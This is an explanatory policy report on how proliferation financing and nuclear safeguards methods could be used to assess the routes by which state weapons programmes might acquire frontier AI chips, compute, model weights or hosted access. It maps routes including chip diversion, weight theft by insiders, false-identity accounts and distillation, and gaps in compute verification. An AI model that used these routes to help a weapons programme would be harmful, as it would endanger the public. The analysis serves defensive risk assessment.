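# Assessing the routes by which frontier AI could reach state weapons programmes

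## What these risk assessments are and what they cover

A proliferation financing risk assessment is a government's study of how money, goods and know-how could reach people trying to build weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Proliferation means the spread of these weapons and of the missiles or other systems that deliver them. Financing includes raising money for a weapons programme (through theft, smuggling or the wages of workers abroad), moving that money past sanctions, and spending it on parts that few suppliers would knowingly sell to the programme. Governments use the results to decide where banks, customs officers and investigators should focus.

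Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a comparable problem. A state weapons programme might want specialised chips, rented computing power, a copy of a model, or just an account with the company that runs one. Somebody holds each of these, and rules limit who may have some of them, but those rules can be evaded. The assessments offer an established method for analysing such risks. Officials designed it around money and machine parts, though, and it does not fit AI in every respect.

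### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

The latest American example is the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026), with data up to 31 January 2026. Treasury staff wrote it in consultation with the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others. It rests on four definitions:

- *Threat*: people or organisations, or their activity, "with the potential to cause harm". They may be state authorities, agents of a state, or outsiders who help either one, knowingly or not. They exploit the US financial system to move resources that could buy WMD, delivery systems or the "goods, technology, or expertise" for building them, or that could support a WMD programme by raising revenue.
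- *Vulnerability*: a feature of a country or a private firm that a threat actor exploits to get components or financial services "it would otherwise be prohibited from acquiring". It may come from weak or incomplete laws, from authorities' failure to investigate or disrupt networks properly, or from circumstances peculiar to one country.
- *Consequence*: what follows directly when a threat exploits a vulnerability. In this field it means that funds, assets or other economic resources reach a proliferation network, which can then acquire or improve a specific WMD capability.
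- *Risk*: a function of the other three. It is "a summary judgment, considering the impact of mitigating measures, including regulation, supervision, and enforcement".

Here, "function" means that officials weigh the parts and reach a view. The method statement gives them no scores and no rule for combining the parts. Their view already takes existing laws and enforcement into account, so it describes the risk that remains.

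One case in the US Treasury's assessment illustrates threat, vulnerability and consequence. In December 2024 US prosecutors indicted a dual US-Iranian national who worked for American microelectronics companies, together with the director of an Iranian company. They allege that the pair set up a Swiss front company, which contracted with US manufacturers for advanced semiconductors and navigation components, and that the technology went on to Iran. The threat is the director and his customer, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The vulnerability lies with manufacturers who mistook an Iranian buyer for a Swiss one, and with an insider who could help the purchases go through. The consequence, according to the prosecutors, was navigation systems for attack drones, one of which killed three American service members in January 2024. Such drones are not WMD, but the assessment includes this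 case and other Iranian and Russian drone procurement, so in practice it also covers delivery systems and some conventional arms.

### How the method spread

The obligation began in 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 called on states to prevent the financing of weapons of mass destruction, aimed chiefly at non-state groups. From 2006 the Council added resolutions on North Korea and Iran. None of these resolutions defined proliferation financing in concrete terms, according to *Crafting Robust Proliferation Financing National Risk Assessments*, a 2024 policy brief from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The United States published its first standalone assessment of proliferation financing risk in 2018 and describes it as the first in the world.

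In October 2020 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against illicit finance, revised its Recommendation 1 to require countries, banks, certain other businesses and firms that deal in digital assets to identify, assess and mitigate their proliferation financing risk. FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation*, published in June 2021, is not binding and prescribes no single methodology, but it suggests six stages: scoping, planning, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, analysis, evaluation with follow-up, and updating. It treats risk as a function of the same three factors, and distinguishes inherent risk, the risk before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them.

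At that point FATF could list only five jurisdictions with a published assessment: the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar, Latvia, Portugal and the United States. HM Treasury published Britain's *National risk assessment of proliferation financing* later in 2021. The RUSI brief covers 23 assessments published between 2015 and 2023, most of them combined with studies of money laundering or terrorist financing. *Guide to Conducting a National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2024) notes that FATF now requires national assessments as part of its mutual evaluations, which check how well countries comply.

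American law also requires these assessments. The U.S. Treasury's *2024 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* cites the amended Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act as its basis. Editions came out in 2018, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and they have come to describe more channels. Treasury's summary of the 2018 edition focuses on the dollar, the accounts that banks hold with one another, shipping, and makers of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its summary of the 2022 edition adds the theft and trading of digital assets. The 2026 edition has a heading on abuse of the "global technology ecosystem", which mainly covers North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities and the use of digital assets to move money.

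### Whose rules count

FATF and the United States use nearly the same terms for subjects of very different scope. For FATF, proliferation financing risk refers "strictly and only" to the breach, non-implementation or evasion of targeted UN financial sanctions. These are orders to freeze the assets of people and organisations listed under the UN's North Korea and Iran sanctions regimes, and of those who act for them. Under this definition, a threat is a listed party or someone who works for it. Countries may assess a wider range of risks, but FATF does not require or examine the additional work.

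The US Treasury uses a broader definition than FATF, covering UN sanctions, its own sanctions, sectoral sanctions (which restrict dealings with a whole part of an economy) and US export controls. This difference determines whether AI falls within an assessment at all. If a smuggler ships AI chips to a Russian missile designer who has no link to North Korea or Iran, the shipment is outside FATF's definition, because the UN sanctions regimes on those two countries don't cover Russia, but it meets the American definition if US export controls apply to the chips.

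The advantage of the narrow definition is that a bank can check a customer against a list, and an examiner can check whether the bank did so. But the UN sanctions list for North Korea contains only 75 entities and 80 individuals, while the UN experts who monitored the country named 2,306 companies and 2,090 individuals in their reports as allegedly connected with prohibited activity, by the RUSI brief's count. Thailand's assessment rated its risk as medium to low and found no Thai involvement, although the same UN reports had linked several companies in Thailand to North Korea. Fatima Alsancak, who wrote the brief, argues from such cases that countries should look at the whole network and how it raises money. Only six of the 23 assessments consider threats from countries other than North Korea and Iran.

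She also found that only four of the 23 explicitly consider consequences, and most of those do so only in a limited way. This matters more for AI than for centrifuge parts, because centrifuges clearly help a uranium enrichment programme, but how much an AI model helps a weapons programme is perhaps the most disputed question in the subject. There are few official examples of how to answer such a question.

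### What there is to acquire

Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations over text, code and other data, repeatedly adjusting a large set of internal numbers to improve the model's output. The final numbers, called the *model weights*, are stored in files. Anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further on a specialised subject.

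Training takes *compute*, the computing power that chips supply. Developers train advanced models in large data centres, where special networking equipment joins thousands of AI chips into clusters, according to *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from about mid-2024 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. A developer can buy the chips or rent time on a cloud provider's chips. Running a finished model also takes compute, but answering a single question takes far less than training the model.

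A company can release a model it has trained in two main ways. With a *hosted model*, the company keeps the weights on its own machines or its cloud provider's, and users send in questions and get answers back. The company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, and the company then has little practical control over the model, whatever the licence says. *Distillation* can transfer some of a hosted model's abilities to another model without access to its weights. Someone collects a large number of the hosted model's answers and trains the other model on them, and the company may notice only heavy use.

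Some of these items are easier for authorities to trace than others. CFG considers chips easier to trace because they are physical, whereas people can share data, algorithms and models with almost no effort. Even with chips, the quantity matters more than the individual item. Some American universities report holding 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and CFG doubts that every chip should count as dual-use. A customs officer learns much less from finding one AI chip than from finding one controlled centrifuge part.

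### Diversion, lawful acquisition and a state's own development

*Diversion* occurs when an item or service reaches an end user, or is put to a use, that its supplier or government did not authorise. The Swiss front company is an ordinary example, if the allegations are true. With AI, a reseller could send export-controlled chips on to a military laboratory, or a weapons institute could open an account with a hosted AI service under a false name.

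A state can also acquire AI lawfully. Its engineers may download an open-weight model whose licence permits their use, or buy chips that fall below export-control limits. It can also develop its own AI by having domestic companies or institutes train models for it. CFG similarly distinguishes between a state intentionally building a dangerous model, repurposing an existing open one, and hijacking a closed one. Real cases may combine these routes, so it makes sense to label each step rather than the whole programme. For example, a domestic laboratory might train its own model on smuggled chips and improve it with answers from a foreign hosted model.

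The distinction exposes a weakness in the borrowed method. Under the American definition, a vulnerability lets an actor obtain something that it would otherwise be *prohibited* from acquiring. Diverted chips and stolen weights fit that definition, but a lawful download does not, because nothing prohibits it. An assessor who read the definition strictly could score the open-weight route at zero, however much the programme gained from it. The U.S. Treasury also counts loopholes in the law as vulnerabilities, so the assessor might answer that the missing prohibition is itself a loophole. The method cannot settle whether it is a loophole or a deliberate choice to let people share software, because that is a political question.

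Existing controls are closer to the second reading. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods, covers some software but excludes software "generally available to the public". The EU's dual-use regulation has the same exclusion. When CFG surveyed the main multilateral frameworks in mid-2024, none explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use, though CFG thought that entries for software used in weapons development might cover them indirectly.

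The definition of consequence also needs extending. It covers funds, assets and economic resources. A crate of chips is an asset, and a file of model weights arguably is too, but a useful answer from a hosted model is closer to the "expertise" in the definition of threat. For AI, it makes more sense to assess consequence by *uplift*, which is how much better the weapons programme does with the AI than it would have done without it. This extends the official method, and no finance ministry has endorsed it in the assessments discussed here.

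### AI in the 2026 assessment

The 2026 American assessment does not mention AI models, weights, compute or any other aspect of artificial intelligence, either as things a proliferator might want or as tools it might use. In the most closely related passages, the U.S. Treasury discusses dual-use technology in general and warns that illicit actors look for weak controls around "new and emerging technologies", but its examples are IT workers and digital assets. One case involves an export-controlled server that a payments company allegedly helped foreign customers to buy. In another, a smuggling network bought electronics for Russia, some of which can be used in nuclear and hypersonic weapons and in quantum computing.

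This omission is not a finding of low risk. The document is about finance, and its account of methods draws on US cases and enforcement actions since the 2024 edition, so a route that has led to no prosecutions or sanctions will hardly show up in it. The drafters did have access to people who know the chip trade, since they consulted the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls on AI chips. FATF's advice for its own field also applies quite well to AI: a country without known cases does not necessarily face a low risk, and it may use scenarios and groups of operational experts to judge its exposure.

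Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a companion document, the 2026 money-laundering assessment, lists AI tools among the means by which illicit actors move funds. No government appears to have published a comprehensive assessment, by this method, of the separate risk that a weapons programme will try to acquire AI itself.

Anyone who wants such an assessment has to assemble it from documents written for other purposes. Intelligence assessments bear on threat because they cover states' intentions and capabilities, though the public versions usually omit the evidence. Export-control guidance lists the items that need a licence and the warning signs companies should look for in customers. It indicates fairly well where officials see weaknesses but is a poor guide to how often anyone exploits them. Congressional reports can draw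 on company records and testimony that outsiders never see, but they may also reflect the politics of the committee that wrote them. AI developers publish risk reports on what their models can do and how they guard them. These reports come closest to evidence on consequence, but developers are judging their own products, and they may design their tests more around a lone amateur than a state with laboratories and trained staff. Independent research covers the remaining topics unevenly, from the security of model weights to the tracking of chips.

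## How the routes to a weapons programme are mapped

An analyst has to work out how a weapons programme could obtain an AI capability before judging how likely it is to do so. Each possible *route* is a sequence of steps by which the capability passes from its holder to the programme. For each route, the analyst records the asset, its holder, the means of acquisition, the intermediaries, the end user, and the weapons task the asset would serve.

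One case in the US Treasury's 2026 assessment illustrates most of these entries. In June 2025 a Spanish national living in the United Arab Emirates pleaded guilty in connection with a conspiracy to export American radios to Russia without a licence. The asset was 200 military-grade radios, and the holder was a small American distributor. The means was a purchase, which the buyer planned to follow with an illegal export. The buyer was one intermediary, and he planned to use a freight forwarder in Latvia as another. The end users were in the Russian government. The route failed because US customs officers detained the shipment.

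The last entry is empty because the Treasury does not say what the Russians wanted the radios for. The intended use matters much more for AI than for military radios, because the same model could draft letters for a defence ministry or write simulation code for its missile designers.

### The links in a route

Five kinds of AI asset could be worth acquiring. For each, the analyst adds a particular end user and a particular task.

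| Asset | Usual holder | Lawful means | Unauthorised means | What the programme still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chip companies, distributors, data-centre owners | Purchase within export rules, or manufacture at home | Diversion through resellers or front companies | A model, electricity, engineers |
| Computing time | Cloud providers | Rental in the user's own name, where rules allow it | Rental through a customer who hides the real user | A model, engineers |
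| Model weights | The developer, or anyone once it has released them | Download of an open-weight model, or training at home | Theft by an intruder or an insider | Chips or computing time, engineers |
| Model answers | The provider of a hosted model | An account that the provider's terms permit | An account under a false name | Staff who can check the answers |
| Expertise | Researchers and engineers | Hiring, teaching, published papers | Concealed help from people whom the law bars from giving it | Most of the above |

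The analyst tests whether a route needs a particular link by removing that link and considering what the programme would use instead. Rented computing time can replace chips, and a hosted model can replace both weights and chips. The table lists no substitute for people who understand the weapons problem.

Intermediaries are usually the easiest links to replace. In June 2025 American officials sanctioned one person and eight entities over a shipment of sensitive machinery to Iran's defence industry. According to the U.S. Treasury, two Chinese companies were responsible for shipping the goods, the ship's registered owner in Hong Kong prepared to falsify the paperwork, and a charterer in Singapore coordinated the cargo. Many other firms could have done each of these jobs, so sanctioning one firm mostly delays a route rather than closing it.

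Holders of a resource can be harder to replace than the intermediaries who move it. If one freight forwarder turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another, but few companies make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips as narrow and amenable to monitoring.

### Routes taken from known cases

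The Treasury finds routes by collecting cases and sorting them into types, which it calls typologies. The 2026 edition has 20 case studies, each tagged with its main threats and vulnerabilities. The alleged Swiss front-company scheme, for example, has tags for Iran, Switzerland, digital assets, front companies, intermediaries and unmanned aerial vehicles.

Counting the tags shows roughly what recurs. Front or shell companies are tagged in 11 cases, China in 12, and advanced technology in only one. Companies that hide the real buyer are therefore a good place to start when investigating diverted AI chips. But the tags don't record the order of events or what each place contributed. "China" may mean that a front company was registered there, that North Korean workers lived there, or that goods passed through. The analyst has to go back to the full account of a case to work out the route.

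A case can also suggest a route to an asset other than the one stolen. Prosecutors allege that two North Koreans hid their nationality to get jobs as developers, one at a blockchain company in Atlanta and the other at a token company in Serbia. Once their employers trusted them with access to digital assets, prosecutors say, North Korean members of the team stole tokens then worth about $915,000 in two thefts. The same sequence of false identity, remote job, trust and access could lead to the theft of model weights. The case makes this route plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried it.

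Typologies miss routes that have led to no prosecutions or sanctions, and investigators may be slow to find the others. In January 2024 US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with smuggling American electronics to Iranian military suppliers between 2007 and 2020. If the charges are right, the scheme ran for about 13 years, and an analyst working from public cases could have missed it throughout. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes a similar objection to two standard computer security frameworks, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Both describe how attackers operate, but they were built retrospectively around observed behaviour.

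Some routes never lead to prosecution. For example, a lawful download of an open-weight model leads to no indictment, even if a weapons institute benefits from it.

### Routes worked out from what is technically possible

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, uses *acquisition path analysis* to identify routes a state could take towards nuclear weapons, whether or not any state has taken them. A state could divert material it has declared to inspectors, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, import material illicitly, or combine these.

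Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, who worked at the agency, give the four steps in its internal guide:

1. Collect information on the state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities.
2. Identify the technically plausible paths and draw them.
3. Assess each step on each path, given the state's technical capabilities and the actions open to it.
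4. Estimate how long each path would take.

The agency then sets technical objectives for the steps along each path and chooses inspections and other measures to meet them. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency had completed this work by the end of 2022 for 133 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, describe software that standardises the analysis across states. The software sets a detection target for each step and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of checks needed to meet it. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* presents a more formal version, which models the state's capabilities as a network, ranks all the plausible paths through it, and then assesses the state's and the inspectors' options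 strategically.

This approach can find routes that nobody has used. It also needs no evidence of bad intent, which is why the IAEA can apply it to states with no interest in weapons. For AI, the analyst would start with a country's chips, data centres, developers and engineers, add the foreign services its institutes can use, and estimate how long each path to a usable model would take. The method suits domestic development especially well because it starts from the state's own capabilities.

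Applying this method to AI raises two problems. First, the IAEA learns what a state possesses from declarations and inspectors, but no international body has comparable access to AI data centres. Second, physics limits the IAEA's list of paths, because every path has to end in one of a few materials that only certain processes produce. An AI model might help at many points in a weapons programme, so there is no single end product to work backwards from. Even in the nuclear field, estimates of how long a path takes are uncertain and open to bias.

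### Measuring the difficulty of a path

A list of paths is of limited use until someone compares them. The most developed public scheme for comparing them is the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). The forum is a group of national nuclear programmes that cooperate on new reactor designs, and it wanted designers to make those reactors unattractive as sources of bomb material.

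Analysts using the forum's method assume that a state will try to build a weapon, rather than estimating whether it will, and study how well the reactor system would resist the attempt. They divide the path into acquiring nuclear material, processing it and fabricating a weapon, and split these stages into smaller segments. They then use six measures to describe how strongly the path resists the state. The forum offers example scales from "very low" to "very high" but leaves the final choice of scales to the analyst.

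| Measure | Example in the nuclear method | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Probability that the attempt fails for technical reasons, given the state's skills | Carries over, but needs frequent revision |
| Cost | Share of the national military budget needed each year | Carries over |
| Time | From under three months (very low resistance) to over 30 years (very high) | Carries over with much shorter intervals |
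| Material type | Five grades of uranium and plutonium, ranked by a state's likely preference | No direct equivalent |
| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards notice the diversion or misuse | Carries over to unauthorised routes only |
| Detection efficiency | Electricity capacity covered per day of an inspector's work | Carries over poorly |

The forum's cost rule leaves out the price of the civilian reactor system and counts only what the state spends to misuse it. The same rule would exclude the price of a national data centre built for ordinary business and count only the extra spending for the weapons work. That can make domestic development look very cheap, which may well be correct for a country with a large AI industry.

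The Generation IV International Forum expects technical difficulty to fall as a state learns, so an estimate that is right today will probably be too high later. Estimates for AI will also need revising because better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The Forum's time scale needs changing too, since its "medium" interval of one to ten years would group several generations of AI models together.

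Detection probability means little on the lawful routes, where there is nothing forbidden to detect. The nuclear method has a partial parallel in *breakout*, where a state openly abandons its treaty obligations and speed matters more to it than concealment.

Material type is the hardest measure to replace with an AI equivalent. The forum puts highly enriched uranium at the attractive end of the scale and low-enriched uranium at the other, where making a workable explosive is "essentially impossible". No known grade of AI model is useless for every weapons task, and a model that is excellent at one task may be poor at another. The nearest substitute is uplift on the particular task, which has to be measured by testing rather than inferred from a general ranking of models.

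The forum itself points out faults in the detection efficiency measure. A reactor that uses thousands of separate fuel pebbles may be hard to misuse because there are so many of them, yet it scores badly because inspectors have more to count. An AI version of the measure, such as the number of cloud customers each analyst reviews per day, would similarly reward a provider for checking customers quickly and carelessly.

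The Generation IV International Forum also treats two kinds of adversary separately. The adversary in *proliferation resistance* is the state that hosts the reactor, and in *physical protection* it is an outsider who wants to steal material or information or sabotage the plant. The measures for physical protection are the outsider's probability of success, the consequences, and the resources that protection requires. An AI assessment needs both categories, because a government that turns its own AI industry to weapons work resembles the host state, while one that steals weights from a foreign company resembles the outside thief. Chips that a foreign reseller diverts fit neither category well, because the holder sells them.

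### A small route tree

An *attack tree* starts with the adversary's goal and splits it into sub-goals. The adversary must achieve every sub-goal at an "and" branch, but only one at an "or" branch. *Path Analysis*, an undated online guide for security staff, recommends using such models to find chokepoints and the smallest sets of controls that block the important paths. In the generic tree below, a weapons institute wants useful help from an AI model on one task.

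- **Goal: useful AI help on the chosen task (and)**
  - Specialists who can pose the problem and recognise a wrong answer
  - Data and facilities to test the results
  - Access to a capable model **(or)**
    - A hosted model **(or)**
      - An account in the institute's own name
      - An account through an intermediary
    - A model that the institute runs itself **(and)**
      - Weights **(or)**: lawful download, theft, or training at home
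      - Compute **(or)**: lawfully acquired chips, diverted chips, or rented time

The hosted branch contains two routes and the other contains nine, for a total of 11. The nine come from combining each of three sources of weights with each of three sources of compute, assuming that an institute which trains its own model runs it on the same compute. At least two routes involve no diversion or theft: running a downloaded model on lawfully acquired chips, and running a model the institute trained itself on such chips. Using an account in the institute's own name or renting computing time may be lawful, depending on sanctions, export rules and the provider's terms.

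If governments and companies completely stopped both weight theft and chip diversion, six of the 11 routes would remain. To close all 11 on the AI side, they would have to block both kinds of hosted account, as well as either every source of weights or every source of compute. They could also close every route by denying the institute its specialists or its test facilities, because every route needs both. Older non-proliferation controls, which have little to do with AI, target these.

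Risk depends more on how well the best remaining route works than on how many routes remain, since the institute needs only one good route. Suppose, with invented figures, that the institute could finish its task in six months with diverted chips, in eight with chips it can acquire lawfully, and in twelve without AI. Stopping the diversion would then delay the programme by two months. An assessor who compared diverted chips with no AI would put the delay at six months, three times the real figure. Six months would be correct if the lawfully acquired chips could not run a suitable model and no other route remained. Lawful purchase and domestic development therefore belong in the tree even where nobody proposes to restrict them.

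A tree of routes can be split indefinitely. Theft could come from an outsider or an insider, the insider could be an employee or a contractor, and so on. The Generation IV International Forum faces the same problem with reactors and warns that adding detail can rapidly multiply the number of pathways. It advises analysts to begin with coarse paths, group similar ones and examine a representative set. Analysts can sensibly stop when another split would change neither the estimate nor the control that applies.

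Describing the adversary more exactly also removes branches from the tree. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A poor state with few engineers probably can't train a capable model at home, so analysts can remove that branch for it, but not for a rich state with its own chip industry. None of this proves that a tree is complete, and two competent teams may well draw different ones. Known cases help by showing which branches somebody has used.

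### Why nuclear accounting only partly fits AI

Nuclear inspectors can compare the material that should be in a plant with what they measure there. How often they check depends on how quickly a state could turn missing material into a weapon component. The Generation IV International Forum gives the IAEA's intervals as one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium that needs much more work.

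Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The copy needs no conversion and works as soon as the thief has suitable hardware. Scher and Thiergart therefore rely on strong security to prevent weights from leaving a data centre, and on inspectors to closely monitor what happens inside. These measures cannot contain an open-weight model, because its weights are already public, and Zhang notes that the developer cannot recall them.

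Chips resemble nuclear material much more closely. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check they stay there. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because such centres may be hard to find and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across several sites.

However, knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. To address this, the paper discusses *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors verify it, for instance by re-running some of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. According to the paper, measurements such as power consumption could help classify the work, but would probably not be reliable against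 a well-resourced state trying to deceive the inspectors.

Chip-hours are also an unstable unit for these accounts. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer chip-hours, so a remainder that was too small to matter one year may be enough a few years later. Small remainders are also harder to dismiss because a run can be spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that even clusters of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. In November 2024 they judged that most of the mechanisms they reviewed still needed years of research and development. Their proposals are designed for agreements on large training runs, so they are less useful against a weapons institute that only wants to run a model it already has.

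## Threat from states that want AI for weapons

How dangerous a route is depends on which government it leads to, so an assessor judges threat state by state, asking whether each government wants help with weapons and how well placed it is to get it. Most public evidence concerns money, electronics and machine parts, so it supports fairly confident judgments about weapons procurement but much weaker ones about AI.

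### What a threat rating rests on

The evidence concerns a state's intent, capability, past procurement and access to intermediaries. The U.S. Treasury's 2026 assessment includes an example of each for North Korea.

Intent is clearest where a government announces a programme and then tests the results. North Korea announced a five-year military expansion plan in 2021, and by the end of October 2024 it had launched 11 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Capability includes money as well as skill, and in February 2025 North Korean hackers stole digital assets worth $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. North Korea's past procurement includes at least three containers of firearms that a Chinese national shipped from California in 2023. He was acting for North Korean officials, who wired him about $2 million.

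A state can continue to do substantial business through intermediaries even as fewer countries host them. The number of countries known to host North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four in 2024, and by late 2025 only China and Russia remained. Between 2023 and mid-2024, the bankers in China and Russia handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Treasury calls the overall threat "elevated" and separates main actors from other ones, but it gives no country a high, medium or low rating. Its evidence could support a scale such as this:

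- *High*: recent evidence of all four kinds, covering several types of weapon or several channels.
- *Medium*: recent evidence of procurement, but for a narrower programme or with gaps elsewhere.
- *Low*: evidence that the government has ended its programme or is dismantling it.
- *Unrated*: too little evidence to choose.

The last category keeps a lack of information about a state's use of AI from passing for a low threat.

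### Six states in the American assessment

A state can be the *end user*, whose weapons programme receives the goods, or a *place of transit*, where front companies, banks or shippers help somebody else's programme. The ratings in this table use the scale above and are based on the Treasury's evidence on weapons procurement in general. They are not official and do not measure interest in AI.

| State | As end user | As place of transit | Inferred rating as end user |
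|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Nuclear weapons and missiles | Little described | High |
| Iran | Missiles, drones and a nuclear programme | Passes arms and money to allied groups | High |
| Russia | Drones and other arms, chemical and biological weapons | Gives North Korea access to banking | High |
| China | Not assessed | Bank accounts, front companies, suppliers | Unrated |
| Pakistan | Long-range ballistic missiles | Little described | Medium |
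| Syria | The former regime's chemical weapons | Possible source of leftover material | Low |

Iran's rating reflects both strong evidence of procurement and recent damage to its capability. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium. The United States struck three Iranian nuclear facilities the following month. Bombing can destroy facilities without changing a government's aims, and the Treasury finds that Iran still uses complex evasion schemes to support its missile, nuclear and drone programmes.

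Russia is both a buyer and an intermediary. It buys American dual-use electronics through layers of shell companies, and the US Treasury says it also continues to procure for chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to the Treasury, Russia's central bank also organised a secret channel for North Korea through a small bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-occupied region of Georgia. Couriers delivered millions of dollars and roubles in cash to North Korean accounts there. North Korea was the end user of that scheme, so it is not evidence of Russia's own weapons procurement.

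Pakistan is harder to rate. In October 2024 the United States added 16 Pakistan-linked entities to an export restriction list. Nine were front companies and procurement agents for a Pakistani company listed since 2014, and seven had contributed to the ballistic missile programme. The Treasury's evidence is recent and specific, but nearly all of it concerns missiles. An assessor who cared only about missiles could reasonably rate Pakistan high.

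Syria shows how quickly a state's intent can change. The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor is cooperating with international inspectors on the old chemical and nuclear programmes. The remaining threat is that terrorist groups or other countries might acquire material or know-how left over from them.

The omission of China as an end user matters most for AI. The Treasury has a heading for Chinese individuals and entities that help others evade sanctions, but none for China's own nuclear or missile forces. The evidence on transit locates accounts in China but does not establish who in Beijing knew about them. Of the roughly $4.2 billion that alleged Iranian shell companies sent in the transactions Treasury analysts studied, 89% left accounts in China operated by Hong Kong entities. The United Arab Emirates is in a similar position. Companies there received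 72% of a further $4.3 billion in the same data, but the Treasury does not accuse the country of building weapons of mass destruction.

The Treasury has also changed the order of the main actors between editions. It says it put North Korea and Iran first in 2018, and Russia and North Korea first in 2024. The 2026 edition again puts North Korea and Iran first. Without a scale, readers cannot tell whether the threat from Russia fell or the threat from Iran rose.

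### The intelligence agencies' list

American intelligence agencies released their Annual Threat Assessment in the same month, and AI features prominently in it. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, describes its three broad categories (the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors"), with AI and quantum computing as the critical emerging technologies. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the agencies regard China as the most prominent competitor.

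Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, named Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan as the most significant nuclear threats to the United States, as reported in NDTV's *China, Pakistan Developing Nuclear Missiles That Put US Within Range*. She added that Pakistan's missile work could lead to ICBMs able to reach the country. So the US intelligence agencies treat China and Pakistan as end users, whereas the Treasury describes China only as a conduit and lists Pakistan under "other".

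The two lists differ because the Treasury focuses on sanctions and export controls, while the intelligence agencies look for danger to the United States, whether or not anyone broke a rule. For AI, an assessor needs the agencies' list as well, because a state with a strong AI industry may never need to smuggle anything.

The agencies also find that selective cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea increases the threat from each, according to ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026). This cooperation makes it harder to rate each state separately. North Korea may have few advanced chips, but a partner could let it use some or run a computing job for it. The agencies' general finding does not show that this has happened.

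### Whose judgments these are

All these judgments come from one government, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites and competes with China in AI. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), Gabbard told a House committee that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessments and not her own views. That removes her personal views as a source of bias, but the assessments could still be biased by national interests. Many of the Treasury's cases are indictments, which no court has yet tested.

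Some outside support comes from FATF, which in June 2025 named North Korea, Iran and Russia as the main proliferation financing threats, drawing on submissions from its global network. The United States co-led the project with Japan, so this support is not fully independent. The IAEA's finding on Iranian enrichment is better evidence because it came from inspectors with their own access.

The governments concerned reject much of the American account. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, and Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine. In December 2024, Pakistan called American sanctions on its missile programme biased. China opposes sanctions imposed without UN approval and says it strictly controls dual-use exports. North Korea, by contrast, openly declares its nuclear weapons. These statements concern weapons and trade, so they leave open how any of the five states uses AI.

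### Evidence that weapons bodies use AI

Showing that a state's nuclear weapons programme uses AI requires evidence that a body in the programme has access to AI, that its staff use it, and that they use it on a weapons task. A national AI strategy and large purchases of AI chips do not establish these facts, although the programme may be using AI.

Several known cases establish part of this chain. None of those in the table establishes all of it.

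| Evidence | AI involved | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| A front company for North Korea's Munitions Industry Department placed IT workers under false identities, according to the Treasury | None named | Raising money for weapons |
| North Korean IT workers used Anthropic's Claude models to win and keep remote jobs, as Anthropic reported in August 2025 | Hosted model | Raising money |
| Hackers working for North Korean military intelligence allegedly stole defence and technology information, in a case that the Treasury describes | None named | Espionage for military purposes |
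| A payments company allegedly helped foreign customers buy a controlled server, and a Moscow supplier buy parts for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, according to the Treasury | None named; use of server unknown | Unclear |
| AI is already in use in combat, a point that Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes from the intelligence assessment | Unspecified | Conventional military |

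In one of the two North Korean IT cases, an arms department employs IT workers. In the other, North Korean IT workers use Claude. These may be different people, and Anthropic described the second group using Claude to pass interviews and do ordinary programming for their employers. The money they earn may well pay for missiles, which would make this proliferation financing in the Treasury's sense, with AI as a tool for earning revenue. The two cases together are not evidence that the arms department uses Claude for weapons work such as missile design.

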